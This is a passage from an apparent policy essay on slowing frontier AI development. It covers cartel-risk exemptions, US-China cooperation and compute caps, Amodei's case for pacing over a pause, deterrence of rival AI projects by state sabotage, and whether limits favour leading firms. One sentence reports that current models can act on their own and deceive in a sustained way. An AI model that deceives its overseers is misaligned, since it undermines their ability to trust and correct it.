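Companies could use the exemption to form a cartel, agreeing to release fewer models to keep prices high while claiming to do so for safety. A narrow exemption could cover only safety limits, bar companies from discussing prices or customers, and require a government official to approve any agreement. The United States did something similar in 2020, when it used the Defense Production Act to let competing suppliers coordinate the production and distribution of medical goods during the COVID-19 pandemic.

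### China and the limits of a domestic slowdown

An American law, accord or exemption can't slow a Chinese developer. Amodei proposes using part of the American lead and protecting the rest with export controls on chips. According to Mowshowitz, the second essay supports three bills on such controls. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it can hold China back in ways other than racing.

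Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown is not enough, and Amodei's figures support part of that view. Amodei wants one or two extra years for safety work. If American companies took even one year and Chinese developers kept going, most or all of a lead of six to twelve months would be gone before the work was done. The shortfall would be larger on Lifland's estimate that the work needs many years.

Slower American progress might slow China too, because followers learn from the leader's models. Tighter export controls might also lengthen the lead. Neither is certain to allow a slowdown of a year, let alone several, so one long enough to satisfy either Amodei or Lifland probably requires Chinese cooperation.

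Amodei's third step is to seek such cooperation while keeping the export controls. These aims partly conflict. A lead gives the United States room to slow down and something to bargain with, but China may be reluctant to accept a limit that keeps it in second place. China would have more reason to agree if it thought that losing control of AI would endanger its own government.

The United States and China have made modest progress so far. In September they took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which could help after an accident but would not limit development. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

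A stronger agreement could cap the computation used in a training run. Inspectors would track advanced chips and check what their owners were using them for. Research is harder to monitor than chips because a small team can find a better algorithm without a large data center. Better algorithms would let a country train more capable models within the cap, so the agreement would also have to restrict some research or lower the cap over time.

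### Pacing or a full pause

Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development first and then negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely.

The first argument is strong against a pause by one country but doesn't apply to a pause that China joins and both sides can verify. The second is partly personal, because Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, every year of delay will mean deaths it could have prevented. That is no reason to go faster for someone who wants only the lowest total risk of catastrophe, but someone who also counts the people AI could save may accept a little more risk to have it sooner.

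Mowshowitz objects to the third argument, saying that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than shows, that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk very small. If they can't, pacing only delays the catastrophe.

Amodei also explains why he opposed a pause in 2023 but wants to slow down now. Early models could not act on their own or deceive anyone in a sustained way, so studying them to make later AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good reason to have waited until now, but a weak reason to prefer pacing to a pause. If he is right about current models, researchers would still have plenty to study during a pause in building more capable ones.

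### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree might still deter each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction, mentioned earlier. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run and, if those failed, attack power supplies or data centers. Since each state would expect this response, neither would try to gain dominance.

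The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive without requiring states to trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 3 from joint restraint and 4 from racing alone. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, racing alone has a lower expected payoff than joint restraint once the chance of sabotage is above 25%. The threat is believable if the state making it fears losing the race more than it fears retaliation.

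Each side must also know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections. If it is unclear what would provoke an attack, a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A company under threat also has a reason to hide its work and fortify its data centers, which would make restraint harder to verify.

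Only states can use this kind of deterrence. OpenAI can't threaten to sabotage Anthropic, and the American government has easier ways to stop either company. Deterrence could support an agreement between countries by making a secret breach less attractive, but it would not replace evaluators or a speed limit at home.

### Who gains from slower rules

The companies asking for limits are also ahead in the race. Scientific American calls Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI "politically fraught" because the company wants to slow a race it is helping to lead. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a skeptical blog post, points out that a company with billions of dollars in revenue would keep earning during a pause while its competitors made no progress.

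David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic's proposals could affect smaller developers because they apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. But Radar Digital notes that a company would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This protects most small companies, but it does less for a well-funded newcomer, which might spend $1 billion on research long before it earned anything.

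Whether a limit protects the leader depends on its design. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another. If both have to wait 90 days after every new model, the leader stays ahead. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, the follower can use its own models immediately and catch up. A cap on capability, like the one OpenAI proposes, also helps the follower, because the leader has to stop at the cap until the follower reaches it or the cap rises. The objection that limits protect incumbents is therefore strongest against a waiting period for everyone and weakest against a cap.

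A rule proposed for selfish reasons can still be a good one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies interested only in profit can want a slower pace because the race endangers them all. A sincere leader and a selfish one might therefore ask for the same law, so nobody can infer a leader's motive from the request alone.

Karpf objects to letting companies decide. A company that sets its own pace can change it when its shares fall or a competitor catches up, and its executives answer to investors rather than to the people at risk. Amodei accepts much of this when he asks for regulators who could block Anthropic's own models. But Anthropic would still have helped to write the rules, chosen their thresholds, and supplied much of the evidence about what is dangerous. Legislators will need the companies' expertise, because few outsiders have seen the most capable models. Legislators can depend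 on it less by requiring evaluators to report to the government, and by hearing from smaller competitors and independent researchers before setting the limits.
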